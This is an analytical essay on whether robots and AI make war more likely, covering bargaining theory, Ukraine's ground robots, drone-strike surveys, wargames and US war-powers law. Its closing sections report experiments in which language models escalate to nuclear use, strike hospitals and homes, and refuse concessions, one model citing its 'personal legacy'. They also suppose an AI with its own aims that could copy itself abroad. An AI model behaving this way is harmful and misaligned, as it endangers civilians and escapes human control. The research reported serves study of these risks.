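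AI may also give countries more to fight about. Lindsay gives the example of Taiwan, which may matter more to the United States because it makes the most advanced chips. A more valuable prize narrows the bargaining range even if war is as destructive as before.

He also argues that using force without risking soldiers can make a country look irresolute. Suppose half of all governments would sacrifice soldiers for some aim and the other half would not. If an attack requires soldiers, only the determined governments will launch one, so the target knows its attacker is determined. If robots are enough, every government that wants the aim may attack, so the target learns nothing about the attacker's resolve. The target might reasonably hold out, or kill some of the attacker's citizens, to see whether the attacker gives up.

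The political scientist Amy Zegart (2014) challenged the accepted idea that the most believable threats are those that require sacrifice from whoever makes them. Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* describes her later research, which includes a survey of 259 foreign military officers. She argues that in long, inconclusive wars, resolve is more about continuing to fight than about starting. A government that is losing soldiers may soon have to stop, whereas one that is losing only drones can go on for years, and its enemy knows this.

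Her argument is narrower than its conclusion might suggest. It concerns advanced drones, essentially pilotless fighter jets, which were still in development when she did the research. It also assumes that a state with armed drones is threatening a state without them. She expects opponents to develop countermeasures, after which the threat could no longer be carried out at so little loss.

Within those limits, Zegart and Lindsay may both be right, because they are considering different threats. Suppose a government values some aim at 0.02, on a scale where the larger prize is worth 1. It would not accept a loss of 0.05 to send soldiers, but it might accept a loss of 0.01 to launch drone strikes. Its threat to strike is believable because it would lose less by striking than the aim is worth. But the strikes give the target no reason to expect an invasion, so a target that can endure them has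 no reason to concede anything important. This would also produce the pattern Gartzke predicts, in which governments use force more often, over smaller aims, and with fewer clear results.

### Fighting over a third country

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, models two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. It concludes that advances in autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the chances of success, lowering war's economic cost, or increasing the political benefits of fighting. These effects are uncertain, and each would only marginally increase the incentive for competitors of the United States to use force.

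Judging by the bargaining model, some of these changes are more dangerous than others. Lower economic costs shrink the range of deals both sides would accept, and larger political benefits can eliminate that range because they act like a private benefit from war. Better odds of winning mainly change the terms of a deal, but they become dangerous when the stronger side can't prove its strength, a problem Lindsay expects with secret weapons.

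The dissertation advises the United States to use new technology to improve its own chances of success and to mobilise more cheaply, instead of trying to reduce the economic cost of fighting. The aim is to make American promises to defend other countries more believable. A competitor is less likely to invade a country if it expects American forces to arrive. (A survey in the dissertation found that robots had no significant effect on Russian public support for an intervention.)

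In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, other RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, include less costly aggression among six possible routes to a major war. They think all six are unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, and nuclear weapons and human oversight would still restrain those leaders.

Nuclear deterrence is the strongest of these reasons. A nuclear exchange would kill millions of people no matter who or what fought the opening battles, so robots can do little to lower the expected cost of a war that might become nuclear. But this is less reassuring for countries that have no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them. Burdette and his colleagues are also writing about the next big war, while Gartzke expects robots to make the most difference in small wars.

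Cheaper machines may not make war cheaper. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), by Burdette and other RAND researchers, examines what happens when armies can field machines in large numbers. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* explains that an autonomous aircraft needs no ejection seat, life support or trained pilot, so a country could field a larger force for less money. But if its enemy does the same, both may spend the savings on more machines and lose as much as before.

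### Casualties in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of whether machines can take people out of danger. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) reports that the country's ground robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. By October the Defence Ministry's monthly count was above 31,000, according to Charter 97's *Украина в четыре раза увеличила число миссий наземных роботов на фронте* (2026). A battalion commander quoted in EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026) gave the 80% figure for the Third Army Corps. Most of these robots carry food and ammunition forward or bring wounded soldiers back, through areas where Russian drones would target a human driver.

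Some robots now attack as well. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault that put no Ukrainian soldiers at risk on the ground. Russian drones stopped it. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* quotes a captured Russian soldier who said he saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered.

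Robots have presumably saved many Ukrainian drivers and stretcher-bearers, but uncrewed systems have also made the front so deadly that armies need robots to cross it. Drones caused roughly 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties in the war in Ukraine, according to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's journal. Vision of Humanity puts Russia's dead and wounded at about 1.4 million, and Charter 97 reports record Russian losses alongside a record number of robot missions.

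The protection lasts only as long as the supply of robots, because people have to take over the work when the machines run out. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, which forced Russia to send troops and armoured vehicles on supply runs again. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's own count is lower, at 3,213 since 2022, though the exact number matters less here than the return of troops to supply runs.

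*Ghost in the Machine* (2025) discusses control of territory by recalling a 1950s warning from the American general Matthew Ridgway. He thought that trying to win cheaply with aircraft and ships could leave a gap that only large numbers of foot soldiers could fill. A leader may therefore choose war expecting to lose machines and later find that he has to send people.

Taking soldiers out of an attack does not make it harmless to civilians. On 6 July 2026, Russia attacked Zaporizhzhia with drones that used AI to find their targets and that their operators could no longer control. The drones were targeting fuel canisters near a petrol station, but one exploded close to three people running for shelter and killed them. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, calls it the first reported case of autonomous weapons being used against civilians. A navigation error apparently caused the deaths, so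 they don't support Gartzke's prediction that armies will attack civilians on purpose.

None of this shows whether robots tempt leaders into war. Russia invaded in 2022, before either side had ground robots in large numbers, and Ukraine uses them because it is short of soldiers. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line held increasingly by machines because Russia has so many more people. The Russian government has kept fighting through enormous losses without needing robots, by paying volunteers and keeping most of the deaths away from Moscow. Replacing those volunteers with machines would save the Kremlin a great deal on signing bonuses, but Putin already has little to fear from voters' reactions. The political temptation should be greater for an elected president who could not have stayed in office after 1.4 million casualties and believes that robots would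 prevent any.

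## Evidence from drones, surveys, wargames and law

Robots will tempt a president in this way only if voters, officers and Congress react as he expects. Voters must object less to a war that puts no soldier at risk, officers must be more willing to recommend it, and Congress must allow it. Drones have been in use long enough for researchers to test parts of this, mostly by asking people about hypothetical conflicts.

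### Voters and drone strikes

In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) gave more than 3,000 Americans mock news stories about a planned US attack in Yemen. About 300 people read each of the 12 versions. The attack would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and its aim was to hit terrorists, punish a state that threatened oil shipments, stop mass killings or save a government from its internal enemies. Readers of the drone stories learned that no American personnel would be in danger.

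People supported drone strikes more than ground attacks whatever the aim, and more than strikes by piloted aircraft except when the aim was to stop mass killings. But the differences were small, and choosing drones over ground troops changed support by about as much as support usually differs between men and women. Attacks on terrorists were the most popular, whether carried out by drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones might tip a closely divided public toward war but would not make an unpopular war popular.

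Even the small effect may not come from the soldiers' safety. Readers who learn that the government has chosen drones may also infer something about the conflict, for example that the ground there is especially dangerous. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, therefore ran three new versions of the experiment in which the weather determined whether drones or ground troops would attack. Readers could then infer nothing about the enemy from the choice of weapon, and support for the two kinds of attack no longer differed. This casts doubt on the idea that voters are more willing to use force when their soldiers are safe, since an attack by ground troops still put soldiers at risk.

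In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, the political scientist Lin-Greenberg (2019) found a much larger effect. He asked 1,609 American adults about a plan to destroy a rival state's chemical weapons plant, and varied the attackers and the odds of success.

| Attackers | Approval if success is unlikely | Approval if success is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | 15.6% | 53% |
| Piloted aircraft | 20.3% | 61.3% |
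| Drones | 40.1% | 77.1% |

Using drones instead of ground forces raised approval by about 24 percentage points at either level of risk. Better odds of success raised it by 37 to 41 points, so more people approved of risking soldiers in a mission that would probably work than of risking only drones in one that would probably fail. In a July 2014 poll about air strikes in Iraq, which Walsh and Schulzke discuss, more Americans wanted a combination of piloted aircraft and crewless weapons than crewless weapons alone, perhaps because they expected the combination to work better. Crewless weapons may therefore increase public support more by improving the odds of success than by sparing soldiers.

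Approving of a plan also differs from wanting an attack. When Lin-Greenberg asked another 303 Americans whether the United States should launch the mission, with a moderate chance of success, 61 per cent said yes to ground forces, 52 per cent to a piloted bomber and 57 per cent to drones. Chance could easily explain these differences. The sample was small, but large enough to reveal a gap of 24 points. Lin-Greenberg suspects the question was unrealistic, because nobody asks ordinary citizens whether to launch an operation. Many respondents thought someone had to stop the chemical weapons, and may have cared little about how.

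Military officers answered the same question very differently. Among the 78 American officers in the study, 2 of the 25 who considered ground forces would have launched the mission, compared with 8 of the 26 who considered a bomber and 17 of the 27 who considered drones. A third of the drone group mentioned the low risk to US forces. But the other 10 officers who considered drones would not have launched it, and some officers feared that a failed attack would provoke the very use of chemical weapons it was meant to prevent.

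These groups are small, but a jump from 8 to 63 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance. Officers may feel the loss of soldiers more than most of the public does, and so have more to gain when machines take over the danger. That would match the earlier calculation, in which robots changed an elected president's costs far more than a dictator's. But officers also know more about what can go wrong on a ground raid, which could explain their answers instead.

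### Surveys outside the United States

Europeans seem to prefer drones too, though perhaps for other reasons. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany about retaliation for a fictional terrorist attack on their own country. In all three countries people preferred drone strikes to traditional military operations. Ethical and moral objections lowered support for the strikes, but telling people that drones reduce the danger to soldiers made no significant difference. Respondents may have known this already, or they may like drones because they think of them as precise.

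The survey of Russians in the RAND dissertation found that robots had no significant effect on support for a military intervention, and that moral arguments could influence support the most. The survey tested only one scenario, and Russian leaders have less to fear from public opinion than elected leaders do, so even a clear effect would have been weak evidence about what the Kremlin would choose.

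Most of this research concerns attacks on terrorists, which may make the public look more permissive than it would be about a war between states. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* raises this concern about experiments on autonomous weapons. Nearly all of those experiments have used American respondents.

The largest recent survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), was about military AI in general. In January 2026, 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries including China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States, rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from recommending evacuation routes to an automatic defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The automatic defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its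 average rating was below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89.

The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point of that belief was associated with 0.45 points more support, and each extra point of hawkishness with 0.17. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were no less supportive of the six uses overall, though they were more opposed to the fully autonomous one. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and his colleagues suggest that some of them may expect rival countries to build such systems anyway.

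These answers show that few publics would stop their armed forces from using AI, but they don't show that AI would make people more willing to fight. None of the questions involved a choice between war and peace, or between a robot and a soldier. The link with hawkishness may also arise because people who already favour force welcome any new means of using it.

### What officers do after losing a drone

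Surveys like these concern the decision to attack, but how leaders respond to losing a drone also helps determine whether a small clash becomes a war. For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg put 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each acting as the planning staff of a US air operations centre. A hostile country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four randomly chosen teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. The teams had 30 minutes to plan a response.

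All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunia, and two of them also wanted to send forces across the border to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that had lost a drone recommended strikes. One of these teams agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that had lost a drone proposed protests, threats of sanctions, shows of force and fighter escorts for later flights.

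Seven games is a very small sample, but all three teams with a dead crew chose strikes and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, the chance that they would be the three with a dead crew was 1 in 35.

Anger played some part. An Army colonel whose team had lost the crew said the gloves were off, and people on the drone teams joked about where to bury the survivors. But most of the discussion was about preventing further attacks. The drone teams worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected, and one threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again. He accepts that repeated losses could weaken this restraint, especially in a country with few drones.

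In a survey experiment with similar results, 158 US officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when rescuers had saved the pilot. So the officers were responding to whether a person had been on board, as well as to whether anyone had died.

The players in these games were Americans with military backgrounds, who might advise a president but would not have to face voters. They also knew that nobody would die because of their plans. Politicians might be more cautious, or might come under more public pressure to avenge a dead crew.

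### Iran in June 2019 and other lost aircraft

President Donald Trump faced much the same choice in June 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy drone that had cost about $130 million. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that it would have made a big difference if there had been. He wrote on Twitter that he had stopped a strike ten minutes before it was due, after a general told him it would kill 150 people, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

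Trump's restraint fits the wargames, but he had come close to bombing Iran over a drone. By his own account, he held back to avoid Iranian deaths rather than American ones. One incident is also not enough to tell what he would have done if a crew had died. His restraint did not settle the conflict between the two countries, which were at war less than seven years later.

Two incidents in 2015 come closer to a comparison. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia denied having lost any aircraft. In November, Turkey shot down a Russian jet and its pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, and imposed sanctions on Turkey. The death probably mattered, but a second shootdown within two months might have angered Moscow more than the first even if the pilot had survived.

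Russia's denial suggests another reason for restraint. A government can keep quiet about a missing drone much more easily than about a missing pilot. During the Cold War the United States generally refused to acknowledge drones it had lost over communist countries, even when its rivals paraded the wreckage through their capitals. In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces shot down an American pilot, Scott O'Grady, whose six days in hiding became a major news story. The loss of a Predator over Bosnia that August attracted far less attention. Silence makes it easier for a government to back away from a clash, but voters may never learn how close their country came to fighting.

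### Easier starts and milder escalation

Lin-Greenberg expects drones to make military confrontations more frequent but less likely to escalate. Because drones carry no crew, leaders are more willing to send them and less troubled by losing them. In *Game of Drones* (2019), he suggests that this will make drones attractive for violating a rival's airspace or reinforcing a claim to disputed territory, as China does by flying them near contested islands in the East China Sea.

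Whether this leads to fewer wars depends on the numbers. The table uses invented figures to compare two ways a country might watch a rival's border.

| | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Missions a year | 10 | 40 |
| Chance of a shootdown on each mission | 5% | 15% |
| Expected shootdowns a year | 0.5 | 6 |
| Chance that a shootdown leads to strikes | 60% | 5% |
| Expected rounds of strikes a year | 0.3 | 0.3 |

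The country with drones loses 12 times as many aircraft, but each loss is only a twelfth as likely to lead to strikes, so the danger of serious fighting is the same. If drones had merely replaced the 10 crewed missions, the danger would have fallen by three quarters. Lin-Greenberg's theory of restraint concerns drones that replace crewed aircraft. Here, the extra missions cancel out the benefit.

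Some evidence supports each of these changes. In another round of the wargame, teams had to choose an aircraft to photograph a suspected Katunian training camp from near the border. Six of the seven teams sent only a drone. The seventh sent a drone and a crewed plane together because it thought Katunia was less likely to fire on a plane with people in it. Three other teams also thought a drone was more likely to come under fire, and someone on one team suggested using a drone as bait to see how Katunia would react. Because the teams had orders to fly, their choices show which aircraft they preferred, but not whether they would have chosen to fly the mission if they had no drones.

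A case from 2017 more strongly suggests that drones may make states more willing to start confrontations. Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone deep inside Pakistani airspace, after one of several Iranian drone incursions that year. Iran had rarely violated Pakistan's airspace before, although it had hundreds of crewed aircraft capable of doing so. The shootdown did not lead to serious escalation. Lin-Greenberg thinks that Iran's growing drone fleet may have made it willing to fly missions on which it would not have risked a pilot.

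All of this restraint comes from the side that loses a machine. The aircraft in the wargames were unarmed, and the one that Katunia shot down was over friendly territory. When an armed drone kills people, their government has as much reason to retaliate as if a pilot had fired the missile. So the wargames are reassuring about surveillance flights and minor clashes between patrols, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a country opens a war with robots.

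### The record of drone use

The obvious test is whether countries start more military disputes once they have armed drones, but it is difficult to do well because governments keep most drone operations secret. In 2019 Lin-Greenberg judged that there was too little public data for large statistical studies, so he relied on detailed histories of American and Israeli drone use.

More data would not solve every problem, because countries don't acquire drones at random. A government that expects trouble with its neighbours has more reason to buy them, and would probably get into more disputes even without them. If autocrats are especially keen on armed drones, as research mentioned earlier suggests, simply comparing countries with and without drones would also confuse the effect of the weapon with the effect of the regime.

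Leaders also choose where to send drones. If they sent them only where little was at stake, that alone would keep drone incidents small. Lin-Greenberg replies that countries also use drones in serious confrontations, citing American flights over the Baltic states and Chinese flights over the South China Sea. These examples show that leaders don't keep drones out of important disputes, but not that the drone and crewed missions in those disputes were equally dangerous, which a fair comparison would require.

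American drone strikes in Pakistan, which began in 2004, show how hard it is to isolate the effect of the weapon. There were 2 strikes in 2006, 4 in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 119 in 2010. The aircraft were available throughout, but the rules changed in 2008. Until then, the United States had to locate a particular militant leader before it fired. The new rules also allowed attacks on groups of armed men who merely behaved like militants. Strikes fell to 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012, when the government was tightening the rules again to protect civilians.

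Drones probably made it possible for the United States to strike in Pakistan 119 times in a year, since it is hard to imagine it sending pilots or ground troops that often. But drones were also available there in 2006, when the government hardly used them. Having a weapon that puts no soldiers at risk seems to have removed one obstacle to using force, while decisions about whom to kill determined how much force the United States used.

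### The meaning of "hostilities"

American law is also supposed to restrain the president. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* (2019) partly credits such legal requirements for the country usually not going to war lightly. Congress added the War Powers Resolution in 1973, as the Vietnam War was ending. A president who sends forces into "hostilities" without approval must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then end their involvement after 60 days, or 90 if the forces need more time to withdraw safely, unless Congress authorises it. The resolution does not define "hostilities".

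This omission mattered in 2011. The United States began bombing Libya in March, soon handed command to NATO, and continued to support the campaign with intelligence, refuelling and some strikes, including drone strikes. Congress had not authorised the operation when the 60 days ran out in May. In June, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the operation did not amount to hostilities. He gave four reasons: the mission was limited, American forces were in little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the United States was using limited means. Other government lawyers had reportedly disagreed, but President Obama accepted the argument.

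The same question came up in 2025, after the United States began attacking boats that it accused of carrying drugs from Latin America. The strikes had killed more than 60 people when the 60 days ran out. The head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reportedly told members of Congress that the time limit did not apply. An administration official said that drones launched from ships carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the people in the boats to endanger any Americans.

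If "hostilities" exist only when American forces are in danger, the time limit stops applying just when other restraints are weak. A president who risks soldiers has to consider how voters will react to casualties, and he needs Congress to approve a long operation. If machines do the fighting, he can expect less opposition from voters and may not need Congress's approval. The people under attack are in as much danger as before, but neither their deaths nor the chance that their government will strike back elsewhere would trigger the time limit.

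There is a reasonable case for the narrower reading. The resolution was a response to Vietnam, where presidents had committed hundreds of thousands of troops to a war that Congress never declared, and its text refers to introducing armed forces into "hostilities." As early as 1975, government lawyers told Congress that they understood "hostilities" to mean active exchanges of fire between opposing units. Lin-Greenberg's results give some support to the idea that operations without crews are less likely to grow into wars. Koh's test also had limits, since a massive bombing campaign could fail it because of the means used or the risk of escalation, even if every pilot returned safely. The argument for the boat strikes, as reported, relied much more on the safety of American forces.

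However, the House committee that drafted the resolution chose "hostilities" because it thought the word broader than "armed conflict". Lin-Greenberg's teams were also deciding how Americans would respond to losing a drone, whereas a lawyer assessing the risk of escalation has to predict how the other country will respond to being bombed.

Congress rarely uses its war powers. In June 2011 the House of Representatives refused to authorise the Libyan operation, then on the same day refused to restrict its funding. The meaning of "hostilities" matters because it decides what happens when Congress does nothing. If the 60-day limit applies, an operation has to end unless majorities in both houses vote for it. Otherwise it can continue until Congress passes a law to stop it. The president can veto that law, and Congress needs two thirds of each house to override him, so he can keep fighting with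 the support of little more than a third of either house.

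## AI systems as the ones who decide on war

A president who goes to war without Congress still has an office, a reputation and perhaps a child in the army to lose, while an AI system has none of these. No government is known to have let an AI system decide whether to go to war, but armed forces already use AI to help them fight, and leaders may come to rely on its advice about whether to start a war.

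### AI's present role

*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a collection of research on AI and the decision to go to war. It describes two ways existing technology can affect that decision. In automated self-defence, a government lets a system respond to an apparent attack, such as a cyberattack, without human approval. In decision support, a system predicts what an enemy will do or recommends a response, and a person decides. Contractors working with American special forces have reportedly tested a tool of this kind to predict Taliban attacks. Erskine and Miller think AI will inevitably contribute more directly to decisions to go to war, though they accept that this is still speculation.

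Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns decisions made after a war has begun. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the US military used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, a platform for analysing military data. More than 100,000 personnel now use Maven, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A Pentagon official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

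Choosing targets is very different from deciding to go to war, but an AI adviser can influence the decision to go to war by changing the leader's estimate of the odds. In the earlier contest between two equally rich countries, an unbiased leader attacks only if the chance of winning is above 62.5 per cent. If the true chance is 50 per cent and a system estimates it at 70, this leader starts a war that accurate advice would have prevented. A leader with a bias of 4 attacks at anything above 25 per cent, so he would attack with either estimate. Advice that overstates the odds is therefore most dangerous when it reaches leaders who would otherwise be careful.

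Leaders may also find such advice hard to question. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Erskine and Miller point to automation bias, the human tendency to trust and follow what a computer produces. They also worry that people will hold the system responsible for its recommendations and let political leaders "off the moral hook". In the bargaining model, this would lower a leader's cost weight, because a president who can blame the software for a failed war has less to fear from starting one.

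Governments have been most cautious about nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use these weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Governments have made no comparable set of pledges about starting a conventional war. Erskine and Miller note that international talks on military AI have concentrated on weapons and have rarely considered the decision to go to war.

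### Bias without a stake

In Jackson and Morelli's model, a leader's political bias is their share of the gains from war divided by their share of the losses. An AI system with no body, family, property or office has no share in either, so its bias would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. In the model, such a system would be indifferent between war and peace rather than biased toward war.

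The system's choice depends instead on its objective, which is what its makers have trained or instructed it to achieve. If the objective gives the country's losses the same weight as its gains, the system will decide as an unbiased leader would, even though it suffers none of the losses. The ratio of the weight on gains to the weight on losses is equivalent to B, so a system whose objective weights gains three times as heavily as losses will behave like a leader with a bias of 3.

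Even a simple automated defence has such weights built in. Suppose a system fires on an approaching vessel whenever it estimates the chance of an attack at more than 20 per cent. Its designers have in effect treated a missed attack as four times as bad as firing by mistake. If they had thought the two equally bad, they would have set the threshold at 50 per cent. An engineer might choose this number without anyone in government realising that it was a judgement about when to risk a war.

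An AI system with nothing to lose lacks some of the restraints on human leaders, such as the fear of jail or exile after a defeat. It also lacks some of their reasons to fight. With no office to protect, it would not start a war to distract a mutinous army, as Idi Amin did, unless its objective gave it a reason to.

### A system rewarded for winning

Engineers who train a system in simulated wars and reward it for winning might leave out deaths unintentionally, because territory is easier to score. The effect depends on what else they count. The table uses the earlier example of the two countries worth 100, with C = 0.1 and G = 0.4, and counts deaths as part of the destruction. At even odds, the unbiased rival will give up at most 10 for peace.

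| What the objective counts | Chance of winning above which it attacks | Least it will accept for peace at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| All gains and losses | 62.5% | It would pay up to 10 |
| Spoils won and lost, but no destruction | 50% | 0 |
| Spoils won only | 0% | 20 |
| Victory in war only | 0% | No payment is enough |

A system that ignores only the destruction is more willing to fight than an unbiased leader, but a deal is still possible. One that counts only the spoils it wins demands 20, twice what the rival will concede. A system rewarded only for military victory would refuse peace even if offered the rival's whole country, because a treaty earns it no reward. Its reward for victory is a private benefit from war, like the glory a king values.

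### A system that copies a leader

A leader might prefer an AI system that decides as he would. A system that copied his decisions faithfully would have the same bias toward war and turn down the same settlement offers.

The copy may become more dangerous than the original, because a person's bias can change with circumstances. In Jackson and Morelli's example, conquest reduced the ruler's bias from 4 to about 2.1 by giving him more to lose. A system with fixed weights would keep its bias of 4. It would still have less to gain from attacking rivals that were now relatively poor, but having more to lose would not restrain it as it did the ruler. Similarly, a copy of a senator made before his son reached draft age would keep voting for the draft.

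Language models may copy leaders without being asked, since they learn from text about what leaders have done. League and Dawson (2026) report in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that France always invaded Russia in 1812 in their Napoleonic wargames, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models the same crises and changed only the country they were advising. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. They may have been reproducing what they had read about each government, but Jensen and colleagues note that some of the differences could also be sound strategy, since the countries' real situations differ.

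### A system with aims and assets of its own

An AI system that pursued its own aims and controlled its own data centres, power plants and robots would have real shares in the gains and losses from war, so its political bias would be defined in the usual way. No government has put such a system in charge of an army.

If this system valued people only as a means to its aims, it might lose nothing when they died, but it could still lose a lot in a war. In the earlier example, war cost a country 0.1 of the disputed prize. If damage to the system's own hardware made up 0.01 of that 0.1, its cost weight would be 0.1, the same as the dictator's. But if an enemy could destroy hardware worth 0.08 to it, the system would bear more of the cost than the elected president did, and might be more reluctant to fight. It would be less reluctant if it could copy itself to machines in another country.

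If an AI system that decided on war valued people only for their work, a threat to bomb cities would not deter it unless the bombs would also destroy equipment or kill workers it needed. It would also favour ways of fighting that spared machines, even if those methods killed more people.

Peace between two such systems might not be good for anyone else. For example, the systems could agree to trade a crowded province for a chip factory. They would avoid a war that both considered wasteful, but the people in the province would have no say in the trade.

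### Early experiments on language models

Researchers have begun to test how language models decide on war. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several models play invented countries in a wargame. Most escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study prompted much of the later work, but its models are several generations old, and it did not isolate what made them escalate.

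In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested which considerations matter most in an AI model's decision to invade. He asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, to act as the leader of a nuclear-armed power and say, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether it would order an invasion. He used five scenarios, some resembling the invasions of Iraq and Ukraine, each in 128 versions with different prospects and costs. The model answered each version 100 times, and its average score was about 35.

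| Change in the scenario | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Domestic support rises from 25% to 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of a quick victory rises from at most 30% to at least 70% | +22.9 |
| International condemnation becomes universal | −8.9 |
| Deaths among the invader's troops rise from at most 1,000 to at least 10,000 | −7.6 |
| Economic loss rises from at most 2% of GDP to at least 5% | −6.5 |
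| Civilian deaths in the invaded country rise from at most 5,000 to at least 10,000 | −5.7 |

Together the four costs lower the score by about 29 points, while good odds and domestic support raise it by about 48. An unbiased leader could give similar answers if the stakes were worth 10,000 lives, so this difference doesn't by itself show a bias toward war. The size of each effect also depends on the figures Chupilkin chose. The higher death toll would probably have lowered the score more if it had been a million.

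The same problem affects the comparison between soldiers and civilians. Chupilkin finds it concerning that foreign civilian deaths had the smallest effect of the four costs. But the low and high figures differed by at least 5,000 for civilians and at least 9,000 for soldiers, so each civilian death may have affected the model's decisions as much as each soldier's death.

The importance of domestic support also has more than one possible explanation. The model may have been imitating a politician who worries about losing office. But public support makes a war easier to sustain, so even an adviser with no interest in the leader's career might reasonably consider it.

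Four other models answered one of the scenarios, and average scores across all five ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. High military deaths lowered Claude Sonnet's score by 16.7 points, while high civilian deaths had no clear effect. Claude Haiku 3.0, from the same company, reacted more to civilian deaths (5.3 points) than to military ones (1.6). Chupilkin suspects that Claude Sonnet struggled with the scenario, because it was less willing to invade when victory was more likely. Even if each model weighs these factors consistently, a government that switched models could change how they are weighed without knowing it.

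*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether language models would attack civilian targets during a war. In 90 simulations of an air war, each model played six invented countries for 14 turns. Llama 3.1 attacked at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a residential area, in about 67 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini 2.5 in 17 per cent. The models also tolerated more harm as the war went on. The expected number of civilian deaths per strike on a civilian target or a dual-use one, such as a bridge or power station, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

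These models seem to have given civilian deaths some weight. Their possible actions included strikes on five civilian targets and five dual-use ones, but Llama, the most aggressive of the three, struck dual-use targets about 17 times per simulation and civilian ones about 3.5 times. Even a rarely chosen action, though, is likely to happen at some point in a long war. The study also provides little evidence about whether the models would have started the war.

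### Nuclear crises and the effect of a goal

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets near the fighting. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to simulate accidents.

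None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The scoring may partly explain this. Territory moved toward whichever side acted more aggressively, and a big enough lead won the game. Fighting reduced both sides' military strength, but civilian deaths did not affect the score, so the objective was close to one that counts spoils and leaves out deaths. One side's gain was also always the other's loss, so no settlement could improve both sides' scores.

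The models also had a leader's motives to imitate. One side's leader, "Premier Beta", cared about state prestige and his personal legacy. In one scenario, defeat meant prison or execution for the leadership. Claude has no political legacy to lose, but it once reasoned as though it did, justifying a high risk of escalation by explaining that looking weak "would end my personal legacy and the state's global dominance".

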